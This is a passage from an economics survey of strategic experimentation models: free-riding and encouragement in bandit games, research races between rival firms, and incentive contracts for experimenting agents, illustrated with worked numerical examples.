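In their simplest version, only a bad approach breaks down, at rate λ. To compare this with the running example, suppose that the approach earns 2 a year and each breakdown costs 2. A bad approach then earns nothing on average, and the expected payoffs are the same as before, so only the news differs.

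Since confidence only rises until then, the player should either work until the first breakdown or never start. Working until the first breakdown is worth

pg + (1 - p)·sλ/(r + λ),

because a bad approach earns nothing on average before the player switches to the safe alternative. Setting this equal to s gives a cut-off of rs/(rg + λ(g - s)), or 1/6, exactly as with breakthroughs. The joint cut-off for two players is also the same, at 1/10.

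The equilibria differ, however. With conclusive breakdowns, two players in the symmetric equilibrium are willing to start at any belief above 0.138, not just above 1/6. A stretch without breakdowns meets both conditions for encouragement. It is mildly good news, so it leads the partner to join in, and it is never conclusive, so the partner's experience is still useful.

Because of free-riding, each player now begins at less than 3% of full effort when the belief is 0.15, whereas under the joint plan both would work at full effort immediately. If nothing breaks down, they gradually work more and reach full effort after about 3.8 years, at a belief of 0.357. Above that belief, every Markov equilibrium coincides with the joint plan.

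Watching first also has a different effect here. In Keller and Rady's least equal two-player equilibrium, one player works at the lowest beliefs and watches later, when the other takes over. The player who watches first ends up worse off, even though working means giving up more immediate payoff at low beliefs. An early stretch without breakdowns only brings that player a turn at working, which still means giving up immediate payoff.

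### Why encouragement needs impatience

Keller and Rady (2020), in *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, find no encouragement effect when players don't discount the future. Their players add up the expected gap between what they earn and what they would earn if they knew the truth. This total is finite because a free background signal, as informative as a small amount of effort k0 per year, ensures that they eventually learn the truth.

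Let m be the approach's current expected payoff and f the expected payoff of someone who is about to learn the truth. When m is below s, a player wants to work only if the others' effort plus k0 is less than

(f - s)/(s - m).

The player's own value doesn't appear in this condition, so expecting help later can't affect the decision. With discounting, the value does appear, because a player who expects more help has a higher value and so loses more from delay.

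In the running example f = 1 + p and m = 2p, so the limit is p/(1 - 2p). Players stop all effort where this limit falls to k0, regardless of how many players there are. Patience still raises effort, even though it removes encouragement. At a belief of 1/3, two players who don't discount each put nearly all their effort into the approach, compared with 29% when r = 0.25.

### Continuing as a signal of hidden success

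When players see each other's choices but not the results, a player can encourage a partner even after a failure. Renault and colleagues study a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to make a trial. A player who has had a success keeps going forever, so stopping reveals that all of a player's trials have failed, while continuing may mean that one has succeeded.

That possibility is why private results never lead to fewer trials than public ones. But the players can't encourage each other forever. If both were sure to continue whatever happened, neither could learn anything from seeing the other continue. Each would learn only from their own failures and would eventually give up.

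How far encouragement can carry them depends on what Renault and colleagues call the encouragement cut-off. Suppose that a player whose trials have all failed is about to stop, and that the partner has just stopped. If the player makes one more trial, the partner will take it as a sign of success and make one more too. The player thus pays for one trial and learns from two, though the partner's result becomes clear only one period later, when the partner continues or stops. With q, δ, s and g as in the earlier one-trial argument, the player is indifferent when

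s - gp = p·[q + δ(1 - q)q]·δ(g - s)/(1 - δ).

Removing the term δ(1 - q)q, the chance that only the partner's trial succeeds, gives the condition for a lone player's last trial. With monthly trials in the running example, this term lowers the cut-off from 0.172 to 0.108. The joint cut-off is 0.104.

Renault and colleagues prove that the joint cut-off is always below the encouragement cut-off, and that two failures always lower the belief from the encouragement cut-off to below the joint one. Play does not end above the encouragement cut-off, because the player who made the last trial would gain by making another and drawing the partner back in. The total number of trials on a bad approach is therefore at most two below the joint optimum.

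The total number of trials is also at most twice the joint optimum. No player makes a trial once their belief is below the encouragement cut-off, and their own failures alone are enough to bring it there, so each player makes no more trials than the joint plan has in total.

In the running example, the total lies between 26 and 52. These bounds hold when the starting belief is above the single-player cut-off, nobody randomizes in equilibrium, and players hold what Renault and colleagues call reasonable beliefs. This means that a player who sees the partner stop concludes that the partner's trials failed, and does not take a new trial right after the stop as a sign of success. Without the requirement of reasonable beliefs, the total in a Nash equilibrium can reach about 2.3 times the joint optimum.

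Such equilibria don't always exist. Suppose that trials are monthly and the starting belief is 0.18. With public results, players would make one trial and stop. With private results, player 2 does better to wait after player 1's trial, since player 1's next choice will reveal the result. But if player 2 takes a second trial as proof of success, player 1 gains by making one even after a failure, because the belief is then 0.168, well above 0.108. If player 1 always did this, player 2 would learn nothing from the second trial. The players therefore have to randomize, and player 2 can't be sure from a second trial whether the first one succeeded.

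The rule "work while your own belief is above the encouragement cut-off" is an equilibrium only under a restrictive condition. The player due to make the last trial knows that the partner is about to reveal the results of many trials, so one more result is nearly worthless. In the running example, that player has a belief of 0.11 but would need a belief of 0.41 to make the trial.

### Players who can talk, and players who can't come back

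Heidhues, Rady and Strack analyze almost the same game, but each player's results are private and the players can freely send each other messages. They show that honest reports are easy to sustain. A player who has succeeded has no reason to hide it, because they already know the approach is good and the partner's later work makes no difference to them. A player who falsely claims a success convinces the partner that the approach is good. The partner then works forever without reporting anything, so the liar learns nothing more from the partner. Players can therefore reach any outcome with private results and messages that they can reach with public results.

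They can do better still by delaying their reports. Each player works for as long as the joint plan requires, and they share their results only afterwards. Until then, each learns only from their own failures, so their confidence falls half as fast. If they start optimistic enough, the immediate payoff alone makes working worthwhile throughout, so nobody is tempted to pause. In the running example, this requires a starting belief of 0.9. Each player then works for about 2.2 years, and their own failures bring the belief down to 1/2, the myopic cut-off. With public results, the belief would have fallen to 1/10 by then.

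When decisions are frequent enough, the joint plan is an equilibrium from any starting belief, but only if a player's pause leads the partner to believe that a success has occurred and that the partner should work forever without reporting. Renault and colleagues rule out this inference.

Free-riding disappears if players who stop can never start again, because they have no later use for what others find. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2007) and Murto and Välimäki (2011) make stopping final in their models with private results, and Murto and Välimäki focus on how well large groups pool what their members know. Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille (2010), in *On Games of Strategic Experimentation*, compare private and public results when stopping is final. With public results, each player is willing to go on below the single-player cut-off as long as the other does, since each does one player's work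 and learns from two players' results. In the running example, they could continue together until the belief fell to the joint cut-off of 1/10.

When results are private and the approaches are of the same type, players drop out at exactly the belief at which they would quit alone. By staying a moment longer, a player who is about to leave could learn only that the other has left, which is bad news and would confirm the decision to leave. Renault and colleagues do find encouragement with private results, because in their game a partner who has stopped can return.

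### When exploration creates new options

In all these models, the set of approaches is fixed, so extra players can only speed up learning about it. In *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021), exploration adds new technologies. Technologies lie along a line, and their quality follows a Brownian path, changing in small random steps from one to the next. Exploring extends the known part of the line but earns nothing. Exploiting earns exp(w) per year, where w is the quality of the best technology found so far, which every player can use. The players' choice depends on how far the latest technology's quality falls below the best. When this gap is large, finding a better technology would take a lot of exploration, so they prefer to exploit the best one they have.

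Both conditions for encouragement hold here, because a player who keeps exploring alone may narrow the gap and bring the others back, and everyone benefits from what they then discover. Li proves that in every Markov equilibrium at least one player explores at gaps where a lone player would stop. No player leaves all the exploring to others, because one who never explored would gain by taking over at the point where everyone else gives up.

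The next table shows the gap at which exploration stops when r = 0.25, the variance of quality is 1 per unit of effort, and the average payoff of new technologies is constant along the line. A gap of 2 means the latest technology's payoff is 14% of the best one's.

| Players | Joint plan | Symmetric equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 2.49 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 3.74 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 5.64 | 2.00 |

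Adding a second player clearly changes the equilibrium stopping point, but from four players on, the stopping point stays the same and each player explores less in larger groups. When the latest technology is also the best, each of four players puts 73% of their effort into exploration and each of ten players puts in 24%, so total exploration falls from 2.9 to 2.4. Li points out that free-riding also outweighs encouragement in large groups in Bolton and Harris's model, where each player's effort below the myopic cut-off tends to zero as the group grows.

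Li finds that encouragement can outweigh free-riding when the average payoff of technologies rises along the line and the players are patient enough. As the group grows towards the critical size, at which the payoff from the joint plan would become infinite, everyone explores at full effort over an ever wider range of gaps. But Li treats the number of players as continuous, and the critical size can be very small. If quality has no upward or downward trend, Li's patience condition puts the critical size below two, so no actual group qualifies. If quality falls on average by 0.45 times its variance per unit of effort, the critical size is at most 5.8 players. Larger groups qualify only when the average payoff rises very slowly along the line.

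## Racing rivals: which approaches competitors choose

In the games so far, one player's success took nothing away from the others. In a race, the first player to succeed wins the prize, so each player's effort changes the others' chance of winning as well as their beliefs. Racing firms can duplicate each other's work, choose approaches they would not choose if they cooperated, or abandon an uncertain approach too early, though in some races they do none of these.

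Rivalry removes the main reason for free-riding. In the running example (λ = 1, r = 0.25, g = 2, s = 1) with two firms, suppose that only the first firm to have a breakthrough may go on using the approach, while the other returns to the safe alternative for good. A firm that waits then gains nothing from its rival's success. Since only one firm can benefit from a breakthrough, the best joint plan is for both to work at full effort until the belief falls to 1/6, where a lone player would stop. This plan is also an equilibrium, because a firm that slows down only helps the other to win. Starting from a belief of 1/2, the firms reach 1/6 in 0.80 years if neither has a breakthrough, whereas in the symmetric equilibrium without rivalry they never reach it.

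### When rivals can see where the other has looked

In *Rivals' Search for Buried Treasure*, Chatterjee and Evans (2004) study two firms that choose in each period which of two research projects to work on. Exactly one project is right, and each firm sees the other's past choices. Chatterjee and Evans find that rivalry does no harm when the projects differ only in how likely each is to be right.

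In continuous time, neither of two equally fast firms gains by deviating from the joint plan if the other follows it. The plan is to work on whatever approach has the highest hazard, given everything that both have tried. This rule gives the best chance of success by every date, so if both firms follow it, each gets half of the most that the pair can earn. If one firm deviates, its hazard is never above its rival's, so it gets at most half of what the pair earns, and the pair can't earn more than under the joint plan. Both firms may work on the same approach for a while, but this overlap is part of the joint plan too.

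The argument fails if the approaches differ in cost. Suppose that nobody discounts the future, that λ = 1, and that a year of work costs 1 on approach A and 2 on approach B. The pair will eventually find the prize, so the joint plan minimizes expected cost by choosing the approach with the highest hazard per unit of cost. It divides effort equally once the belief in A is 1/3. A firm in a race, however, gains the whole prize by winning. If the prize is large enough, the difference in cost hardly matters, and both firms pursue the highest hazard until the belief in A is 1/2.

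| Initial belief in A | Joint plan begins with | Rivals begin with | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.10 units of effort on A | 0.41 units on A | Too little duplication on A |
| 0.4 | 0.29 units on A | 0.41 units on B | Wrong approach first |
| 0.3 | 0.15 units on B | 0.85 units on B | Too much duplication on B |

Chatterjee and Evans also find that there may be too much or too little duplication when costs are unequal. In the model in Das and Klein's *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (2020), the direction of the error depends on the firms' initial belief. Racing raises the expected total cost in the example by only 4% to 5% in each of the three cases.

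### Secret search

*Strategic Exploration* (Liu and Wong, 2023) analyses rival firms that can't see each other's search. There are very many alternatives, some more promising than others, and at most one is good. Each firm can check a fixed share of them per year, and a check immediately shows whether an alternative is good. The first firm to find the good one wins the prize.

Each firm wants to check the most promising alternatives first, but it also wants to reach alternatives before its rival does. Liu and Wong call these motives prioritization and pre-emption. Both firms must randomize, because if one searched in a predictable order, its rival could search in the same order, one step ahead, and win almost every time.

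The value to a firm of an alternative it hasn't checked is the chance that the alternative is good, multiplied by the chance that the rival hasn't checked it yet. In the only equilibrium, both firms search so that this value stays equal across all the alternatives they have begun to choose among, and they add less promising ones as it falls. If an alternative in this set has initial promise f and the common value at date t is v(t), each firm has checked it by then with probability 1 - v(t)/f. Because the value falls equally fast for every alternative in the set, a firm can't gain by checking one sooner at the expense of another.

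Suppose that two firms are racing to find a prize, and that each would need a year to check every alternative. The prize is in the promising half of the alternatives with probability 75% and in the other half with probability 25%. For the first four months, each firm checks only the promising half, in random order, and covers two thirds of it. After that, a promising alternative that a firm hasn't checked is worth no more to it than an unpromising one, because the rival has probably checked it. From then on, each firm makes three quarters of its checks in the less promising half, although there is still a third of the promising half that it hasn't checked. The firms find the prize after 3.3 months on average, compared with 4.5 months for a lone firm and 2.25 months for two firms that coordinate.

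Both firms thus choose from the same set of alternatives from start to finish. They can't sustain an agreement to split the field, even if all the alternatives are equally promising. Suppose each firm agrees to search its own half first, which takes six months, and then the other half. One firm could instead spend the first three months in its rival's half and the next six in its own, which the rival won't enter until month six. It would then win 62.5% of the time.

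A short deadline can make cooperation possible. If the firms have only nine months and all alternatives are equally promising, there is an equilibrium in which they compete for six months and then divide the remaining alternatives for the last three. Neither can finish its own share early, so neither has time to work on the other's. Competing until the deadline is also an equilibrium.

A slower firm spreads its search over as many alternatives as a faster one but is less likely to check each one. If it concentrated on a few, the faster firm would get to those first. A firm with half its rival's speed has checked each alternative with a probability of at most 1/2 by the time the rival has checked them all. It wins a quarter of the time, although it has a third of the total capacity. The faster firm wins more than its share of capacity because it knows what it has already checked. If it split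 into two firms that couldn't share this knowledge, there would be three equal rivals, and its two halves would together win only two thirds of the time instead of three quarters.

Even a tiny rival slows the search, because the larger firm must stay unpredictable and so can't simply start with the best alternatives. Liu and Wong also consider a prize that grows over time, as when a technology becomes safer, and find that neither firm waits for the technology to mature.

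### Dead ends that nobody reports

In Liu and Wong's model, a failed check rules out one alternative among very many. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, study what happens when a firm discovers that a whole line of research is a dead end. Two firms start on a risky line, and work on it eventually yields either a large prize or proof that the line is worthless. Both outcomes arrive at the same rate, so, unlike in the exponential model, a firm learns nothing from its own lack of results. A safe line offers a smaller prize to the first firm to finish it. Successes are public, but a firm's dead ends and current line of work are private. A firm can't return to a line it has left.

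If the firms cooperated, both would work on the risky line until one of them got an outcome, then share it and move to the safe line. In a race, a firm that finds a dead end moves to the safe line without telling its rival, because a warning would lead the rival to compete for the safe prize. The rival keeps working towards the same dead end.

Secrecy also makes a rival's silence bad news. If the line is good, a rival with rate λ' stays silent for t years with probability exp(-λ't). If it is a dead end, the probability is (1 + λ't)·exp(-λ't), because the rival may have found this out and be working on the safe line without having finished it. Let μ0 be a firm's initial belief that the risky line is good. After t years without news, the belief is

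μ0/(1 + (1 - μ0)λ't).

A firm can therefore give up on a good approach even though nobody has found anything wrong with it. The slower firm gives up first, because its faster rival's lack of a breakthrough is stronger evidence against the approach.

Akcigit and Liu choose numbers that roughly fit drug research. The slower firm needs 38 months on average to get an outcome on the risky line and the faster one needs 15. Both start with a 17% belief that the line will work. After 36 months without news, the slower firm's belief is below 6% and it leaves the line. For each successful risky drug, the firms spend a combined 14.9 years on the risky line, and the drug costs $499 million. If they shared their failures, these figures would be 11 years and $382 million. Nearly all of the lost profit comes from repeating dead ends, and very little from leaving early. Patients waiting for a drug might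 weigh these two losses differently.

Even if the safe prize is worth only $1 after costs, each firm hides its dead ends to protect its chance of winning it, and together the firms lose $19.3 million. This extreme case is fragile because any small reward for openness, such as credit for a publication, would outweigh the dollar. The motive to hide is more believable when tens of millions of dollars are at stake on the safe line.

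Their remedy is to pay firms for reporting dead ends. Both firms leave deposits with a mediator, and the first to prove a dead end receives a fixed payment from the other's deposit. The payment must be large enough that a firm reports at once instead of keeping the safe line to itself for a while. A firm that delays forgoes interest on the payment and risks having to pay if its rival reports first. The payment must also keep a firm that has found a dead end from leaving the scheme without reporting it. Neither firm's expected net payment can be so large that it would rather stay out.

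Akcigit and Liu prove that some pair of payments always meets these conditions and leads the firms to follow the joint plan. When the safe prize is worth $10 million after costs, the cheapest pair is $4.7 million for the slower firm's report and $1.8 million for the faster firm's, and these payments recover $22 million. The slower firm needs a larger payment because its report brings a stronger competitor to the safe line.

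The firms need a mediator because a buyer who has checked information no longer has a reason to pay for it, a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Akcigit and Liu don't present the scheme as practical, since the right payments depend on details of the model. The scheme also requires proof of failure. In the exponential model, a bad approach never produces such proof, so a firm could report only how much effort it had spent without a breakthrough, which is harder to verify.

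### How much the winner should take

In Das and Klein's model, two firms seek the same breakthrough and see each other's choices. An established method succeeds at a known rate λ0. An innovative method is either good for both firms or bad for both. If it is good, firm 1 succeeds with it at rate λ1 and firm 2 at rate λ2, both above λ0. The winner gets a share α of the prize and the loser gets the rest. The share α is 1/2 with no patent protection and 1 with full protection.

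If the firms are equally able, they follow the joint plan whatever α is. Each uses the innovative method as long as its hazard exceeds λ0, as in the argument for Chatterjee and Evans's race.

If firm 2 is slower with the innovative method, under the joint plan it leaves that method while its hazard there is still above λ0. If it stayed, its failures would lower the shared belief in the method, and firm 1, which makes better use of it, would give up sooner. In a race with any patent protection, firm 2 stays longer than under the joint plan because it wants to win itself, and it stays longer still as patents get stronger.

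At the intermediate patent strength α = (r + λ0)/(r + 2λ0), a firm using the established method is equally well off whether its rival wins now or the race goes on. Firm 2 then has no reason to help or hinder firm 1, so it chooses the method with the higher current hazard rate. Das and Klein conclude that the expected time to a breakthrough is shortest at this strength. Firm 2 would leave the innovative method too soon under weaker patents and too late under stronger ones.

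This conclusion overlooks the effect that shapes the joint plan. When firm 2's hazard is the same on both methods, its failures on the innovative one still make firm 1 give up sooner, so the breakthrough would come earlier on average if firm 2 had already left. Solving the model with r = 0.25, λ0 = 0.5, λ1 = 2, λ2 = 1.5 and an initial belief of 0.6 gives:

| Winner's share α | Belief at which firm 2 leaves | Expected years to a breakthrough |
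|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no protection) | 0.527 | 0.820 |
| 0.6 (Das and Klein's intermediate strength) | 0.333 | 0.831 |
| 1 (winner takes all) | 0.302 | 0.834 |

In this example the breakthrough comes soonest with no protection, but only by about five days. Das and Klein suggest that such distortions may help explain why drug research became less productive while patents grew stronger. An effect this small could explain very little of that. The model also takes the amount of research as given, so it leaves out the main argument for patents, that firms might do less research without them.

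### Too much effort or too little

When firms can pay to speed up their research, racing leads them to spend too much. In Whitmeyer's *Distributional Competition* (2026), each firm chooses any probability distribution over the date of its breakthrough, with earlier dates costing more, and the first to succeed wins the whole prize. A firm that beats its rival by a month therefore gets the full prize, but society gains only a month's earlier use, worth about 2% of the prize at an annual discount rate of r = 0.25. Whitmeyer proves that each firm's chance of a breakthrough by any given date is at least as high in a symmetric equilibrium as under a planner who gives all firms the same plan and takes their costs into account.

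Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, hold the total number of researchers fixed but let them choose among problems, and find that too many work on those with high returns. In their example there are two researchers, two periods and two problems, worth 3 and 1. A researcher working alone solves a problem with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 per period, and two working together solve it with probability 1/2. The expected total prize over both periods is 2.50 if both start on the valuable problem and 2.55 if they start on different ones, yet both start on the valuable one. By joining a colleague there, a researcher raises their own expected prize in the first period from 0.375 to 0.75, but half of that 0.75 comes out of the colleague's expected prize. A valuable problem left unsolved is still available in the second period, but each researcher counts only their own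 half of that benefit.

This bias disappears when the chance of discovery is proportional to the number of researchers and they can switch problems without loss. Everyone then works on the most valuable open problem, as a planner would want. Hopenhayn and Squintani point out that patents can't correct the bias, because they grant rights to solutions, not to open problems.

When search is costly, rivals may search too much or too little. In *Duplicative search* (Matros and Smirnov, 2016), two rivals choose how much of an island to search for a treasure, and if they can't avoid searching the same places, their costs use up the whole value of the prize. *Treasure game* studies a similar search in which players see where others have looked. They search too much on small islands and free-ride on large ones, probably because a rival's search of a large island will usually fail, leaving less ground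 to cover for those who waited.

Firms racing each other put in too much effort when they can spend more to get ahead, and too little when they can gain by letting a rival go first. A firm that waits may learn from the rival's failures or, under weak patents, share in the rival's success. When firms have fixed capacity and equal ability and can see each other's effort, neither motive necessarily causes a loss.

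The loser's payoff also matters. In the race at the start of this section, the loser kept its safe income. If the rival's success cut that income from 1 to 0.5, the two firms together should stop at a belief of 1/4, but each would be willing to continue alone down to 1/6. Besanko and Wu's firms, which compete in the product market, also experiment too much when a rival's success hurts them.

Finally, whether the race is efficient depends on how much the discovery is worth to people other than the winner. Whitmeyer, like Hopenhayn and Squintani, assumes that the winner's prize equals the full social value of the discovery. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite an estimate that the social return to innovation is about twice the private return. With a gap that large, firms could spend more than is best for them as a group but less than is best for society.

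## Paying for effort on uncertain approaches

People who work on uncertain approaches often use somebody else's money or share the reward with colleagues. Whoever pays them can usually see whether they have made a breakthrough, but not how hard they have worked. Failure doesn't show that they were idle, because hard work on a good approach can fail and work on a bad one always does.

Suppose an employer hires an agent to try an approach that is good with probability 1/2. If it is good, each period of work brings a breakthrough with probability 1/2. Work costs the agent 1 per period, and the first breakthrough ends the project. The probability of no breakthrough is 1 without any work, 0.75 after one period of work and 0.625 after two. Since an agent can fail with or without working, the employer can pay only for a breakthrough.

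After one period of failed work the belief is 1/3, and another period succeeds with probability 1/6. The bonus in the second period must therefore be at least 6 to cover the agent's cost. In the first period the chance is 1/4, so a bonus of 4 seems enough. But an agent who secretly slacks in the first period has learned nothing, while the employer blames the failure on the approach:

| What the agent does in period 1 | Agent's belief after failure | Employer's belief | True chance of success from work in period 2 |
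|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Slacks | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

An agent who slacked in the first period can now earn a bonus of 6 with probability 1/4, which is worth 0.5 after the cost of working. To prevent slacking, the employer must make work in the first period worth 0.5 too, which requires a bonus of 6 in that period as well.

This can end the project too early. Suppose a breakthrough is worth 8 to the employer and the agent can't pay for the job in advance. Two periods of work bring the employer and agent 1.25 in total, and one period brings them 1. But the employer keeps only 0.75 with two periods and keeps 1 with a single period and a bonus of 4, so it stops after one.

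### Partners who can't see each other's effort

Bonatti and Hörner (2011), in *Collaborating*, find that when partners can't see each other's effort, free-riding leads them to do less work and to postpone it.

Suppose that a breakthrough pays each partner y and a year of full effort costs c. A partner can do a little work now or do the same work a moment later. Doing it now brings forward both the expected prize and the cost, which is a gain at rate r(λpy - c). Waiting might save the cost altogether, because the others may succeed in the meantime. If their total effort is J, this saving comes at rate λpJc. The partner is indifferent when the two are equal, or

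J = r·[y/c - 1/(λp)].

In a symmetric equilibrium with N partners, each supplies effort J/(N - 1). Suppose λ = 1, r = 0.25, y = 6 and c = 1, and two partners initially believe the approach has a 1/2 chance of working. Both start at full effort, but if no breakthrough comes, each partner's effort falls to 31% of that level after a year and 3% after two. Their belief that the approach works falls towards 1/6, the level at which a lone partner would quit, but never reaches it.

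Adding partners beyond two slows the project. At a given belief, J is the same for any number of partners, so total effort, which is NJ/(N - 1), falls as N rises. When the project succeeds, it takes 4.8 months on average with two partners, 7.7 with five and 8.6 with ten. One person working alone for the same prize of 6 would take 7.2 months.

A deadline helps because nobody can postpone work beyond it. In the example, if five partners must stop after a little under 13 weeks, there is an equilibrium in which all of them work at full effort until then. Successful projects then take about five weeks on average, but the partners miss 29% of good projects instead of 20%, and each partner's payoff rises by only 0.6%. The partners must be unable to extend the deadline, because when it arrives they still believe the project is good with probability 0.23, which is high enough that they would all like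 to continue.

Bonatti and Hörner conclude that deadlines reduce the problem but that better monitoring may not, because partners who see someone slacking work harder later. Deadlines can have another drawback when partners can hide their successes as well as their effort. Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014) find in *Delay and Deadlines* that partners who have succeeded hide it when the deadline is close, to keep the others motivated.

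### Dividing the credit

In Bonatti and Hörner's model, all partners gain equally from a breakthrough, whoever makes it. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (Wu, 2024) studies how to divide the reward among researchers who can see each other's effort. The joint plan is an equilibrium if and only if a breakthrough leaves everyone who did not make it exactly as well off as if they had kept their safe income for ever. In that case it is also the only Markov perfect equilibrium.

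In the running example with two health authorities, the safe income is worth 1/0.25 = 4 over the whole future, and a proven drug is worth 8 to each authority. An authority gains 4 when its neighbour finds the cure, which is why it prefers to wait. If it had to pay that 4 to the neighbour, it would gain nothing by waiting. Both authorities would then work at full effort until the belief fell to 1/10, as in the joint plan, instead of slowing down as it approached 1/6.

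The payment can also go the other way. If a rival's new drug cuts a firm's income from 1 to 0.5, the winner should pay each loser 0.5/0.25 = 2. Without that payment, firms work for too long because they fear losing. The winner's own reward doesn't affect whether the outcome is efficient, because a larger prize raises the best joint effort as well as each player's.

The same division works when researchers can't see each other's effort, as long as everyone knows who made the breakthrough. In the example of the two partners, whose other income doesn't depend on the project, the finder should get the whole 12. Each partner would then work until the belief fell to 1/12, which is best for the pair.

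Colleagues may find it distasteful to claim sole credit, or may not know whose idea solved the problem. Wu shows that they can instead divide part of the reward according to how much effort each was putting in when the breakthrough came. They then work equally hard and receive equal amounts, because anyone who worked less would receive less. Promising everyone an equal share whatever they do leads to too little work. These rules can be adapted to researchers who have different amounts of time, but they fail when some are better at the research than others.

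### Funding somebody else's project

In *The Financing of Innovation*, Bergemann and Hege (2001) study an entrepreneur with an uncertain project and no money. An investor supplies funds at rate c per year (with λ = 1), and a success pays R once. The entrepreneur can spend the funds on the project or pocket them. Investors compete, so they only break even, and the entrepreneur gets the rest of R.

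The project is worth continuing until the belief falls to c/R. Funding stops earlier, at 2c/R, because the expected prize has to cover the investor's c and give the entrepreneur at least the c they could pocket. With R = 12 and c = 1, funding stops at 1/6 instead of 1/12. The entrepreneur's share of the prize falls from 83% at a belief of 1/2 to 50% when funding stops, because the investor needs a larger share to break even as success becomes less likely.

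The investor's ability to see where the money goes makes things worse. If the investor sees that the entrepreneur has pocketed this month's funds, nobody has learned anything about the project, so it is still worth funding next month on the same terms. The entrepreneur could live off the project indefinitely, and success would end that income. The investor can make honest work attractive only by releasing money more slowly, and must slow it further as the project's prospects get worse.

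If the investor can't see where the money goes, the belief gap limits this abuse. The investor takes every failure as bad news, even if the entrepreneur never tried, and stops funding after a finite time. Solving the model with r = 0.25 and an initial belief of 1/2 gives:

| | Funding rate at a belief of 1/2 | At a belief of 1/4 | Funding stops at | Project's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for both together | 100% | 100% | 1/12 | 3.28 |
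| Investor can't see the spending | 100% | 100% | 1/6 | 3.15 |
| Investor sees the spending | 60% | 6% | 1/6, never quite reached | 2.39 |

(Bergemann and Hege also give a simple formula for the belief above which an investor who sees the spending funds the project in full. It gives 1/4 here, but it leaves out the entrepreneur's loss from growing pessimism. Solving the full equation gives 0.63.)

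When the investor can't see the spending and funding could last a long time, the entrepreneur is most tempted to pocket money early on, so the investor may provide funds slowly at first and then faster. The published version, *The Financing of Innovation* (2005), describes a trade-off between the two kinds of finance, because an investor who sees the spending can't commit to stopping, while one who doesn't see it must pay the entrepreneur for their private information.

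Hörner and Samuelson (2013), in *Incentives for experimenting agents*, study a similar relationship between a principal who funds experiments and an agent who runs them. The more the agent expects to earn after a failure, the more the principal must pay to motivate work now. In the two-period example, an agent who slacked in period 1 could still earn 0.5 in period 2, which raised the period 1 bonus from 4 to 6. The principal therefore wants to make the future less attractive to the agent. In the efficient equilibria, the agent experiments as much as possible at first, and then play switches to the worst equilibrium available. Samuelson said in a talk on the paper that the relationship weakens or ends inefficiently early.

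### When the employer doesn't know the agent's ability

*Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) lets the employer commit to a complete contract and charge the agent an up-front fee. Hidden effort alone then causes no loss. In the two-period example, the employer can charge 1.25 for the project and let the agent keep the whole 8 from a breakthrough. Hidden ability alone causes no loss either, because an employer who can see effort can pay 1 for each period of work.

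The loss comes when ability and effort are both hidden. Suppose some agents succeed with probability 0.6 per period on a good approach and the others with probability 0.5. The cheapest two-period contract for the less able agents pays bonuses of 6 and charges a fee of 0.5, so they break even on average. A more able agent who took it would gain 0.32, so the employer has to leave the more able at least that much. If the less able work for only one period, with a bonus of 4 and no fee, this gain falls to 0.20. The employer loses 0.25 on each less able agent and saves 0.12 on each more able one, so stopping the less able early pays if more than about 68% of agents are more able. Halac and colleagues prove that the more able always work for as long as is efficient, and that the less able never work longer than is efficient and typically stop sooner.

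An abler agent shouldn't necessarily work for longer, just as a lone player may stop sooner when breakthroughs come faster. Suppose that a year of work costs a quarter of the prize and the initial belief that the approach works is 1/2. In continuous time, an agent with λ = 0.5 shouldn't start, one with λ = 1 should give up after 1.10 years without a breakthrough, and one with λ = 4 should give up after only 0.68 years.

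When more able agents should work for longer than less able ones, the best bonus for the less able rises over time, since they grow more pessimistic and could otherwise put off working. If a payment next period is worth 90% of the same payment now, the bonuses in the two-period example are 5.8 and then 6. An agent who succeeds early has no reason to hide it until the next period, because the later bonus is worth only 5.4 today. An equivalent contract pays the agent in advance and takes money back for failure, much as publishers can reclaim an advance from an author who doesn't deliver.

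### Paying people to try something new

So far the agent has chosen only how hard to work. An employer may also want the agent to try an unproven method instead of a familiar one. Wu's paper on problems of unknown difficulty discusses a two-period model by Manso (2011) in which getting an agent to explore may involve paying for failure.

Rewarding early success can make it more expensive to get an agent to try a new method. Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time in each of two periods. With probability 0.4 the new method always works, and otherwise it never does. Learning it costs the agent 1. An agent who tries it first and goes back to the familiar method after a failure succeeds 1.1 times on average, and an agent who never tries it succeeds once. If every success earns the same bonus, the bonus must be 10 to cover the cost of learning, and the employer pays 11 on average. If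 the employer rewards only success in the second period, trying the new method raises the chance of a bonus from 0.5 to 0.7, so a bonus of 5 is enough and the employer pays 3.5 on average. Rewarding only late success means tolerating early failure, but the more an employer pays for failure, the less reason the agent has to work at all. Manso's analysis centres on this tension.

In Wu's own contract model, an entrepreneur is happy to work but tries too few new approaches. The entrepreneur and an investor both want a breakthrough as soon as possible, but the entrepreneur alone bears the cost c of coming up with new approaches. The investor can't see how many approaches the entrepreneur has tried and can only offer a share of the prize.

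Wu studies this with the smooth breadth-and-depth version of the search model. With Wu's earlier numbers (p0 = 0.75, λ = r = 1 and c = 0.2), the plan that is best for the investor and entrepreneur together spends an average of 1.18 years on each approach. The investor's best fixed offer is about 40% of the prize. An entrepreneur with that share acts as if new approaches cost 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and spends 2.48 years on each. A larger share would bring a breakthrough sooner but leave less for the investor.

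The investor can do better with a share α(t) that changes over time. What matters for the entrepreneur's willingness to open new approaches at date t is

α(t) - α'(t)/r,

where α'(t) is the rate at which the share changes. A falling share gives the entrepreneur a reason to hurry. If the difficulty is known, the investor's best share falls steadily. In the example it starts at about 42% and is down to 39% after two years without success and 32% after ten. In the long run it approaches c/p0, or 27%, the lowest share at which the entrepreneur would open any new approach at all. The investor concentrates the incentives early because an approach opened today raises the chance of success at every later date too. The investor must be able to commit to this schedule. Without commitment, there is an equilibrium in which the share stays constant.

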